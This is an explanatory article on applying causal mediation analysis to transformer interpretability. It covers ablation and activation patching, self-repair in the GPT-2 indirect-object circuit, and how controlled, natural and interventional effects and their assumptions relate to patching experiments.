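# Causal mediation analysis in self-repairing transformers: which assumptions hold and how to correct the estimates

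## Mediation analysis and the inside of a transformer

Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for splitting the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that reaches the outcome by other routes. Epidemiologists and psychologists use it to study how treatments work in people. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to establish which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour and how, now apply it to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They treat a piece of the network as the mediator and use the size of the effect through it to measure how much that piece matters.

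This measure is known to understate a component's contribution when other components compensate for its removal. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found three components that copy "Mary" to the output. When they removed all three at once, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other components made up nearly all of the loss. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation on the same task in logits, the model's raw scores for words. In Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, removing components that supply 0.5 logits of preference for the right name does not lower the output at all. In the 12-billion-parameter model of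 the same family, removing components that supply the same amount lowers the output by about 0.38 logits.

So a component can write the right answer even when removing it does the model little harm. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that, for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-parameter model, removing a layer did less damage than the layer's own output would suggest. They had expected more damage, because removing a layer destroys what it writes and may also break later layers. Removal can therefore understate a component's importance. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) adds that it can also misrepresent what the component was doing.

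### Treatment, mediator and outcome

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) takes a medical example with the same structure from the older literature. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis (blood clots), but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill is the treatment, thrombosis the outcome and pregnancy the mediator. The pill's direct effect raises the risk of a clot, while its indirect effect, through fewer pregnancies, lowers it. A trial that compares women on the pill with women off it measures the total effect, which could be near zero even if the pill causes clots. Pearl cares about the direct effect because it reflects stable biology, whereas the total effect varies with marital status and anything else that changes a woman's chance of becoming pregnant.

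In this example, one path compensates for the other, but neither has to change the other's strength. The pill might add the same risk whether or not a woman is pregnant, in which case the two constant effects sum to a small total. If the pill were instead more dangerous during pregnancy, its effect would depend on the level of the mediator, pregnancy, which statisticians call interaction. Compensation and interaction can each occur without the other, and much of the difficulty in interpreting ablations in transformers comes from treating them as the same thing.

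The causal effect of the pill on a single woman is the difference between two potential outcomes, Y(1) if she takes the pill and Y(0) if she does not. Nobody can observe both for the same person at the same time, which is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers therefore estimate averages over groups, as *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator* explains. Mediation analysis also requires M(1) and M(0), her pregnancy status with and without the pill, and mixed quantities such as Y(1, M(0)), her outcome if she took the pill but had the pregnancy status she would have had without it.

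Confounding is the other difficulty. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. According to Fernainy, Godard-Sebillotte and colleagues (2025), in *Causal mediation analysis*, it can affect treatment and mediator, treatment and outcome, or mediator and outcome. Age could plausibly confound all three pairs here, since it affects who takes the pill, who conceives and who gets clots. A randomized trial prevents the first two kinds of confounding because chance alone assigns the pill, but it doesn't prevent the third because pregnancy isn't randomized. More generally, as *Applying causal mediation methods to clinical trial data* points out, the mediator and the outcome both come after randomization, so hidden causes can still link them.

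According to McGrath and colleagues, the difficulties with a neural network are almost the opposite. The researcher knows the whole causal model, including every parameter, and can read every variable and intervene as often as the computing budget allows. Running the same prompt through the network under each treatment gives both potential outcomes, and one more run gives a mixed quantity like Y(1, M(0)). The difficulty is that the network has an enormous number of internal variables with no obvious meaning.

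### What a transformer computes

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

z_l = z_(l-1) + a_l + m_l

where z_l is the stream after layer l, a_l is the output of that layer's attention and m_l is the output of its MLP.

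Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel; GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. A head compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at earlier positions to set how much weight each one receives. A separate part of the head determines what it copies from those positions into the residual stream. Researchers write heads as layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) applies a nonlinear function to the stream at each position separately.

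After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream by dividing it by a factor proportional to its length. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm for this, and many newer models use a simpler version called RMSNorm. The unembedding matrix then turns the result into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits to probabilities.

Because the final stream is a sum, the logits are nearly a sum too. With the normalization factor held at its current value, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the logit of the correct next token as a constant plus a direct contribution from each component. A component's direct contribution is its output projected onto the direction for that token. If the normalization factor is not held fixed, removing a component can reduce the norm of the stream. Dividing by the smaller factor then magnifies everything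 that remains, which restores some of the lost logit even if no later head or MLP changes its output.

Because of this additive design, the stream carries whatever earlier layers wrote past each component unchanged, so there is a route around any component chosen as a mediator. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) note in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that for an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer. What a head writes at the final position goes directly along the stream to the logits, and it also becomes input to every later layer, which may build on it, cancel part of it or leave it alone.

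### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means running the model with that component's output replaced by something uninformative. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, and suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. Their reference prompts kept the sentence templates but used three unrelated names. If they had averaged over ordinary task prompts, in which one name always appears twice, the ablation would have kept the information that a name was repeated. A third option, resample ablation, substitutes the component's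 output on another prompt.

An ablation can fail to isolate one head if it is applied at the wrong point in the layer. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and passes them through a single projection matrix, which mixes them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an existing implementation that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing. This removes every head's contribution to an arbitrary set of output channels instead of removing one head.

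Activation patching is a more controlled relative of ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. Pick a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a baseline prompt (many papers say "corrupted") that differs from it in the respect under study.
2. Run the model on one of the two and save the output of the chosen component.
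3. Run the model on the other prompt, overwrite the component's output with the saved one, and let everything after it recompute.
4. Compare the result with the same run without the overwriting.

Noising puts baseline values into a clean run to find which replacements break the behaviour. Denoising puts clean values into a baseline run to find which replacements restore it. Noising is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two methods are not symmetric. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. Noising one of them changes nothing, because the other still has its clean input, but denoising either one restores the answer. They suggest thinking of backup heads in roughly this way.

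The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. If one prompt is about Angela Merkel and the other about Joe Biden, patching finds the components that respond to which leader the prompt is about, but misses any that respond only to the topic of political leaders.

Path patching is a variant that restricts the intervention further, to particular routes out of a component. Wang and colleagues designed it to distinguish a head's effect on the logits from its effect on other heads. They patch one head and hold all the others at their clean outputs, so the change can reach its destination only along the residual stream and through the MLPs.

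### The indirect object identification task

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of a task called indirect object identification (IOI). An opening clause mentions two people, the main clause repeats one of them as the subject, and the model has to supply the other, the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 examples, and the model ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

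A simple procedure solves the task by collecting the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced an implementation of this procedure through 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a name to the token just after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 and, less clearly, 0.10 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
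| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 and, less clearly, 5.8, 5.9 | Produce the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from the subject, "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but write against them |
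| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little of this work normally; take it over when the name movers are gone |

There is fairly direct evidence that name movers copy names. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They repeated the calculation with the sign reversed for the negative name movers and got 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

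The last two rows of the table suggest two ways a network could partly offset the loss of its name movers. The negative heads already lower the logit difference in the intact model. If they lower it in proportion to what the name movers write, they will lower it less once the name movers are gone, and the logit difference will fall by less than the name movers contributed. Such a counterweight can work in a purely additive system, like the two paths in the pill example. A backup that stays inactive until another head fails is not additive, because its contribution depends on whether that other head is working. We cannot distinguish the two mechanisms from the drop in the logit difference after a single ablation. Wang and colleagues chose the label "backup" to describe what they saw after a knockout, and Ahmad and colleagues dispute that such heads switch on at all.

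IOI in GPT-2 small is a narrow task in a small, old model, but it remains a standard test case because the circuit is well mapped. Several of the 2026 papers on compensation still use it.

### Two set-ups with one vocabulary

Mediation analysis came to language models fairly late. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) describes most earlier work on what networks encode as correlational. Experiments that intervened on activations began to appear around 2017 and 2018, and the approach spread after 2020. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied Pearl's definitions to GPT-2. The treatment was an edit to the text, such as changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", and the outcome was the ratio of the model's probabilities for "he" and "she". The mediator, like pregnancy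 in the pill example, was a single neuron or attention head.

In the prompt-as-treatment set-up, the input changes from a baseline prompt a' to a clean prompt a, a component's output M is the mediator, and the question is how much of the change in the outcome Y passes through M. For IOI, a might be the sentence about Mary and John, and a' the same sentence with three unrelated names.

McGrath and colleagues instead kept the prompt fixed and made the ablation itself the treatment. The mediators are the components downstream of the ablated one, and the outcome is the logit of the token that the intact model ranks first. The total effect is the change in that logit when everything downstream can respond to the ablation. The direct effect is the change when everything else stays at its original value, which is the loss of the ablated component's direct contribution.

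Both set-ups use the words "direct" and "indirect", for different quantities:

| | Prompt-as-treatment | Ablation-as-treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment | The switch from prompt a' to prompt a | The replacement of one head's output |
| Mediator | That head | Everything downstream of the head |
| Total effect | The whole change in output between the two prompts | The change in output after the ablation |
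| Direct effect | What goes around the head | What the head writes straight to the logits |
| Indirect effect | What goes through the head, including every later response to it | Only what goes through later components |

A numerical example from Rushing and Nanda illustrates the clash. A head contributes 0.5 logits directly to the correct token, but ablating it lowers that token's logit by only 0.2. With the ablation as treatment, the direct effect is -0.5 and the total effect is -0.2, because later parts of the network, including normalization, restore 0.3. If the replacement output came from a baseline prompt, the same run is an instance of noising, and with the prompt as treatment, the 0.2 is the *indirect* effect of the prompt through the head. The 0.3 has no separate name in that set-up because it is already included in the 0.2.

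The small drop after removing the name movers is therefore a small total effect in one vocabulary and a small indirect effect in the other. With the first term, readers are more likely to ask the right follow-up question, which is whether a direct and an indirect effect are cancelling. With the second, they can easily conclude, wrongly, that little information passes through these heads in the intact model.

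The literature uses the terms "total", "indirect" and "direct effect" inconsistently. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as the change in output when a component takes some alternative value, which can be zero or an average. McGrath and colleagues would call that a total effect. The path patching of Wang and colleagues lets the MLPs between a head and the logits recompute, so it counts as direct some influence that McGrath and colleagues would count as indirect. Even when the prompt is the treatment, "natural indirect effect" can refer to two quantities. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that Pearl defined it with the rest of the system at its baseline value, while they follow a later convention and define it with the rest at its treated value. Denoising measures Pearl's version, and noising measures the later one.

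## Controlled, natural and interventional effects

Each of these effects is a difference between two outcomes, and an invented drug trial is enough to show them all. The drug fights an infection, partly on its own and partly by activating an enzyme in the liver. Taking the drug is a, going without it is a', the mediator M is the state of the enzyme, and the outcome Y is recovery. For now, suppose that the enzyme is inactive in every patient without the drug and active in every patient with it. The recovery rates are:

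| | Enzyme inactive, M(a') | Enzyme active, M(a) |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | Y(a') = 10% | Y(a', M(a)) = 30% |
| Drug | Y(a, M(a')) = 20% | Y(a) = 70% |

An ordinary trial shows only the 10% and the 70%. To see the other two rates, doctors would have to block the enzyme in patients who take the drug, or activate it by some other means in patients who don't. The total effect needs only the ordinary trial:

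TE = Y(a) - Y(a') = 70 - 10 = 60 percentage points

With many cases, each effect below is an average of such differences.

### One mediator value for everyone

The controlled direct effect is the effect of the treatment when the mediator has the same value m in every case:

CDE(m) = Y(a, m) - Y(a', m)

The controlled direct effect is 20 - 10 = 10 points with the enzyme inactive and 70 - 30 = 40 points with it active. Both figures are correct. A doctor needs the first if every patient will also get an enzyme blocker, and the second if every patient will get an activator. Pearl calls this framing prescriptive because the researcher chooses the mediator's value to match a policy.

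No controlled indirect effect exists. Fixing the enzyme blocks the path through it, but the direct path has no variable that a researcher could fix to block it. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't give an indirect effect either. The difference, TE - CDE(m), is usually called the portion eliminated, and it is the part of the total effect that would disappear if everyone's mediator were at m. Miles (2022) explains in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that this quantity is useful for policy but does not measure mediation.

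A variant of the drug example shows why the two differ. Suppose the drug does not affect the enzyme, which is active in half of all patients anyway. The drug then adds 40 points in patients whose enzyme is active and 10 in the rest, for an average of 25. Blocking the enzyme in everyone would reduce the average to 10, so the portion eliminated is 15 points, even though none of the drug's effect passes through the enzyme.

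### Each case's own mediator value

Pearl argues for a second kind of direct effect using the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if a new version caused no headaches. A controlled direct effect doesn't answer this question, because it fixes the same aspirin dose for everyone, and in reality people take different amounts. The manufacturer needs the effect of the drug when each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

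Pearl calls effects of this kind natural and the framing behind them descriptive. They can differ completely from controlled effects. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it keeps aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect is nonzero when aspirin is fixed at a sufficient dose.

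Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, had already studied how to separate direct and indirect paths in epidemiology, and their vocabulary is more precise. The natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect each have two versions. When one path changes, the effect is "pure" if the other path stays at its baseline value and "total" if the other path stays at its treated value.

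| Effect | Formula | Question | Drug example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure direct (PDE) | Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a') | What would the drug do if it left the enzyme as it was? | 20 - 10 = 10 |
| Total direct (TDE) | Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) | What does the drug add for patients whose enzyme is already as the drug would make it? | 70 - 30 = 40 |
| Pure indirect (PIE) | Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') | What would the change in the enzyme do without the drug? | 30 - 10 = 20 |
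| Total indirect (TIE) | Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) | What would patients on the drug lose if their enzyme stayed as it was? | 70 - 20 = 50 |

The total effect of 60 equals PDE + TIE (10 + 50) and also TDE + PIE (40 + 20). The other two pairings do not equal it, since the pure direct and indirect effects sum to 30 and the total direct and indirect effects sum to 90.

Pearl's "natural indirect effect" (NIE) is the PIE, but later work also uses the name for the TIE. Miles uses it this way and describes the usage as common in the mediation literature. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) does the same. An NIE reported for the invented drug could therefore be 20 points or 50. The formula shows which effect is being reported. If the treatment outside the inner brackets is a' in both terms, the quantity is the PIE, and if it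 is a in both terms, the quantity is the TIE.

A theorem in Pearl's paper explains how one name could cover both. If patients are taken off the drug instead of put on it, the indirect effect under Pearl's definition is Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a), or 20 - 70 = -50, which is the TIE with its sign changed. So the TIE and the PIE are the same kind of effect, measured from opposite starting treatments. They are equal in a linear system, but in the drug example they differ by 30 points, and that difference deserves its own name.

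### Interaction as a separate term

The missing piece is the mediated interaction:

INT = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') = 70 - 30 - 20 + 10 = 30

These 30 points appear only when the drug's own action and the active enzyme occur together. Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, set them apart in a three-way decomposition in 2013:

TE = PDE + PIE + INT = 10 + 20 + 30 = 60

The TIE is the PIE plus the interaction, and the TDE is the PDE plus the interaction. Choosing between the TIE and the PIE therefore means deciding whether to attribute all of the interaction to the mediator or none of it, which cannot be determined from the data.

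*The Book of Why*, by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, gives an extreme example of interaction, which *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells. A drug activates certain proteins and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so both pure effects are zero and the whole benefit is interaction. Statisticians often treat the interaction term as a nuisance. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that it can carry clinical information, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues take a similar view of interaction in networks.

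In 2014 VanderWeele went a step further and divided the pure direct effect as well. The resulting four-way decomposition depends on a reference value m* for the mediator, which the researcher chooses. In the notation of *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, adapted to the symbols here, it reads:

TE = CDE(m*) + INTref(m*) + INTmed + PIE

INTmed is the mediated interaction from before. The new term, the reference interaction, is the change in the treatment's direct effect when the mediator moves from m* to its natural baseline value:

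INTref(m*) = [Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')] - [Y(a, m*) - Y(a', m*)]

The first bracket is the PDE and the second is the CDE, so the reference interaction is the natural direct effect minus the controlled direct effect. In the drug example, the four terms are 10 + 0 + 30 + 20 if the reference is an inactive enzyme and 40 - 30 + 30 + 20 if it is an active one. Both sum to 60, but the -30 comes only from the choice of reference. The three-way decomposition does not depend on that choice.

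The controlled and natural direct effects are equal in every case if m* is the value the mediator would have at baseline, as when m* stands for an inactive enzyme and the enzyme is inactive in every untreated patient. They are also equal in every case if the treatment has the same direct effect at m* as at the mediator's baseline value, which is always true when treatment and mediator do not interact. If the effects differ in individual cases, their averages can still happen to be equal because positive and negative differences cancel.

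Real patients vary, so the first condition usually fails. Suppose now that half of the patients have an active enzyme even without the drug, that the drug activates it in the rest, and that both halves otherwise respond alike. The PDE becomes 25 points, which matches neither controlled effect. It is their average, half of 10 plus half of 40. Pearl derived this as a general formula for simple models without confounding:

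PDE = sum over m of CDE(m) × P(M(a') = m)

The weight on each mediator value is the share of cases that have it at baseline. The formula fails if a patient's enzyme status also predicts how the patient responds to the drug.

### What interaction reveals about compensation

These definitions give different values for a counterweight and a backup. In the earlier example, a head writes 0.5 logits towards the right answer, but removing it lowers that answer's logit by only 0.2. We treat this head as the mediator and assume that it writes nothing useful on the baseline prompt.

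In one invented network, a later head always cancels 60% of what the first head writes, so when the first head writes 0.5, the later head writes −0.3. Noising the first head on the clean prompt removes both contributions, for a net loss of 0.2. Denoising it on the baseline prompt adds both, for a net gain of 0.2. In another invented network, the first head also writes 0.5, but the later head is a backup that writes 0.3 only when the first head fails on a clean prompt. Noising again produces a net loss of 0.2, because the backup replaces 0.3 of the lost 0.5. Denoising produces the full gain of 0.5, because the backup writes nothing on the baseline prompt.

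| | Y(a') | Y(a, M(a')) | Y(a', M(a)) | Y(a) | TIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady counterweight | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Backup that switches on | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | -0.3 |

The TIE is 0.2 in both networks, so noising alone cannot distinguish them, but the PIE can. The counterweight compensates as much as the backup does, but it responds proportionally and so lowers both indirect effects by the same amount. Agreement between noising and denoising is therefore not evidence that they recover a component's full direct contribution. In the first network, both procedures give 0.2, although the direct contribution is 0.5.

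A negative interaction does not by itself establish that there is a backup, because any later computation that saturates would also produce a negative interaction. The gap between the PIE and the TIE can be very large in GPT-2 small, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a PIE of 2.58 logits and a TIE of 0.29 for name mover 9.9.

### Mediator values drawn from a population

Natural effects depend on the value that a particular person's mediator would have had under the other treatment, and no ordinary trial reveals it. Interventional effects avoid the need to know it. They replace the person's own value with G(a), a random draw from the values that the mediator would take under treatment a among people with the same measured characteristics. The two effects are:

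Interventional direct effect = E[Y(a, G(a'))] - E[Y(a', G(a'))]

Interventional indirect effect = E[Y(a, G(a))] - E[Y(a, G(a'))]

E stands for the average over the population. According to Miles, James Robins first discussed the underlying quantity in 2003, several groups then developed related versions, and VanderWeele and colleagues gave the most widely adopted one in 2014. Miles illustrates it with HIV patients in Nigeria. The treatments are two drug regimens, the mediator is adherence (how faithfully patients take their pills), and the outcome is whether the virus comes back under treatment. The indirect effect compares outcomes when everyone gets the same regimen but adherence is drawn at random either from the levels one regimen would produce or from the levels the other would produce.

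The effect's definition includes the characteristics on which the draw depends. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that drawing from patients of the same age and drawing from all patients give different effects, rather than different estimates of the same effect.

The two interventional effects also need not sum to the total effect. *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* (Yu, Ge and Elwert, 2024) shows how large the difference can be with data from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly assigned housing vouchers to families in poor neighbourhoods. The mediators were neighbourhood poverty and the number of times a family moved, and the outcome was a mental health score. The total effect was 0.084, while the interventional effects summed to 0.002. Yu and colleagues offer these figures only as an illustration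 because they lacked access to the restricted data.

Miles has a more basic objection. Interventional indirect effects do not satisfy what Miles calls the sharp null criterion, which says that a measure of mediation should be zero if no individual has a mediated effect. Rudolph, Williams and Díaz (2022), in *Nonparametric estimators of interventional (transported) direct and indirect effects*, describe the problem using two groups, illustrated here with numbers for the invented drug. In half of the patients, the drug activates the enzyme, but the enzyme does not affect their recovery. In the other half, an active enzyme would raise recovery by 40 points, but the drug never activates it. The drug helps nobody through the enzyme, so the natural indirect effect is zero.

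If we now draw each patient's enzyme state at random from the whole population, half of the draws under the drug are "active", and half of those go to patients who benefit from an active enzyme. Without the drug, no draw is "active". The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10 points. It combines the drug's activation of the enzyme in one group of patients with the benefit of an active enzyme in another.

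Yu and colleagues give the discrepancy exactly for a randomized treatment and a mediator with two values, 0 and 1:

TIE - interventional indirect effect = Cov(M(a) - M(a'), Y(a, 1) - Y(a, 0))

The covariance on the right is between the treatment's effect on a person's mediator and the mediator's effect on that person's outcome. In the two-group example, it is -10. In the original drug example, the drug changes everyone's enzyme by the same amount, so the covariance is zero and the natural and interventional effects are equal. Yu and colleagues simulated simple-looking systems in which the natural and interventional effects had opposite signs.

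Defenders of interventional effects reply that these effects rest on weaker assumptions. Researchers can estimate them even when the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, whereas natural effects generally can't be estimated in that case, even if the common cause is measured. VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen wrote in 2017 that a non-zero interventional effect without any natural effect would occur only in "extremely unusual settings". Rudolph and colleagues say it is unclear how much the problem matters in practice, and *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024) accepts Miles's result but still finds interventional effects informative. Miles answers that the extra assumptions needed to rule out such cases mostly make the natural effect estimable too, which removes the reason for preferring a substitute.

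In many studies of people, interventional effects seem a reasonable substitute for natural effects, provided that nobody presents them as describing a mechanism inside individuals. The substitute exists because researchers cannot observe Y(a, M(a')) for a patient. In a network, they can obtain it for any prompt with one more run, so they have little reason to accept the substitute.

### Which effect a patching experiment measures

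Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that noising measures the TIE and denoising measures the PIE, provided that the prompts come in pairs and each inserted value comes from the prompt's partner. Four runs per pair (clean, baseline, noised and denoised) fill in all four cells of a table like the one for the drug, and subtraction then gives every natural effect and the interaction. Comparing the noised run with the clean run gives the TIE, and comparing it with the baseline run gives the PDE.

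They also observe that mean ablation does not fit this scheme. No prompt produces the average activation, so it is not M(a') for any a', and it defines neither a PIE nor an interaction. They do not say what mean ablation measures instead. The rows marked "inference" in the next table follow from the definitions and are not results from their paper.

| Operation | What the researcher computes | Effect | Basis |
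|---|---|---|---|
| Paired noising | Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) | TIE | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
| Paired denoising | Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') | PIE | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
| Clamping to a constant c on both prompts | Y(a, c) - Y(a', c) | CDE(c) | Inference |
| Clamping to c on the clean prompt only | Y(a) - Y(a, c) | Effect of a controlled intervention on the mediator, but not a CDE | Inference |
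| Resampling from other prompts, in both arms | E[Y(a, G(a))] - E[Y(a, G(a'))] | Interventional indirect effect | Inference |

Zero ablation and mean ablation are both forms of clamping, and nearly everyone runs them on the clean prompt only. The drop that results is not a controlled direct effect, which compares two treatments with the mediator fixed. It is not an indirect effect either, since nothing ties c to what the component would do on a baseline prompt. A little algebra shows how it relates to the standard quantities:

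TE - CDE(c) = [Y(a) - Y(a, c)] - [Y(a') - Y(a', c)]

The portion eliminated is the drop on the clean prompt minus the drop on the baseline prompt. An ordinary ablation score equals it only if the same ablation causes no drop on the baseline prompt, which can be checked with one additional run per baseline prompt. Even then, the score measures the effect that the clamp would eliminate, which can include reference interaction as well as mediation.

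When c is the component's own output on the paired baseline prompt, the second bracket is zero, the portion eliminated equals the TIE, and clamping is the same as noising. No single constant can match the component's baseline output for a whole set of prompts, because that output varies from prompt to prompt.

Resample ablation resembles an interventional effect because it draws the inserted value from a distribution instead of taking it from the prompt's own partner. But the usual procedure compares a run containing a random draw with the intact clean run, where the component keeps its own value M(a) instead of the draw from G(a) that the definition requires. To get a true interventional indirect effect, a researcher would have to insert a random clean output in one set of runs and a random baseline output in the other. Otherwise, part of the measured drop may come from mismatching the component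 with the rest of its prompt, which would cause a drop even if the clean and baseline distributions were identical.

The set of prompts the draws come from plays the role of the measured characteristics. Drawing only from prompts with the same template and the same names in the same positions gives a different effect from drawing across the whole data set. If the conditions single out one prompt, the draw is the component's own value, because an ordinary forward pass is deterministic. The interventional effect then equals the natural one.

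Miles's objection also applies to these experiments. A data set might mix two sentence templates. In one, a head's output changes between the baseline and clean prompts but doesn't affect later layers. In the other, a change in the head's output would affect later layers, but the output is the same on both prompts. Drawing the head's output from across both templates would give a nonzero indirect effect, even though the head has none on any prompt. Paired noising would give zero for every pair.

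## Sequential ignorability and the cross-world assumption

With a network, one extra run produces Y(a, M(a')). Researchers who study people have to infer its average from other outcomes, and the inference needs an assumption about confounding. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, call theirs sequential ignorability. If A is the treatment that a person actually received and X is a list of characteristics that researchers measured beforehand, the assumption has two parts:

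{Y(a', m), M(a)} ⊥ A, given X

Y(a', m) ⊥ M(a), given A = a and X

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Both parts must hold for every mediator value m and every pair of treatments a and a', equal or not. The first part means that the treatment is as good as random among people with the same X. The second means that the mediator is as good as random among people with the same X and the same treatment. Positivity must also hold, which means that every treatment has some chance of occurring among people with the same X, and every mediator value has some chance of occurring among people with the same X and the same treatment.

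Applied researchers usually check a list of four conditions instead. Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, put them in roughly these terms:

1. The treatment and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause.
2. The treatment and the mediator have no unmeasured common cause.
3. The mediator and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause.
4. The treatment does not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome, measured or not.

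Under these assumptions, and leaving out X for brevity, the data determine the average:

E[Y(a, M(a'))] = sum over m of E[Y | A = a, M = m] × P(M = m | A = a')

Suppose that, in a version of the invented drug trial, 70% of treated patients with an active enzyme recover, compared with 20% of those with an inactive one, and that the enzyme is active in half of the untreated patients. The formula gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%, the recovery rate we would expect if everyone took the drug but kept the enzyme state they would have had without it. Imai and colleagues' proof of the formula allows the treatment and mediator to interact.

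### Why randomizing the treatment is not enough

Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment from political psychology. Researchers randomly assigned 136 students to see one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. On average, students who saw the public-order report rated public order as more important (5.43 against 4.75) and were less tolerant of the Klan (2.59 against 3.13). The researchers wanted to know whether the report lowered tolerance by making students care more about public order.

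As in the pill example, randomization ensures that conditions 1 and 2 hold but not condition 3, because nobody randomized how much each student cared about public order. Conservative students might care more about it and also be more sympathetic to the Klan. Concern for order would then be correlated with greater tolerance within each randomized group, even if raising a student's concern would make that student less tolerant.

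On its own, an ordinary randomized experiment can therefore reveal very little about mediation. In *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2012) calculated the range of mediation effects compatible with data from such an experiment when the variables are binary. The range does not determine even the sign of the effect.

### One person under two treatments

Randomizing the mediator as well does not make Y(a, M(a')) measurable. If doctors could switch the enzyme on and off, they could measure Y(a, m) for any m, and so any controlled direct effect. But to measure Y(a, M(a')), they would have to give a patient the drug while setting the enzyme to the state it would have had in that same patient without the drug. They could learn that state only by withholding the drug, and by then the patient would already have gone through the trial untreated.

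Statisticians call such a quantity cross-world because it combines two treatments that one person cannot receive at the same time. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, point out that no experiment on the treatment and mediator yields it, except in the rare cases where a valid crossover trial is possible. Imai (2011), in *Causal Mechanisms*, describes such a trial. In the first round, researchers run an ordinary experiment and record each subject's mediator. In the second, they give each subject the opposite treatment and hold the mediator at the recorded value. This gives each subject's mediation effect, provided that the first round does not affect the second, a condition that would fail for a drug that cures an infection.

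Without a crossover trial, researchers fall back on cross-world independence:

Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a'), for every m

In the drug trial, this means that the state a patient's enzyme would have been in without the drug doesn't predict how the patient would respond to the drug. If the drug helps patients with a naturally active enzyme the most, the 45% figure is too low.

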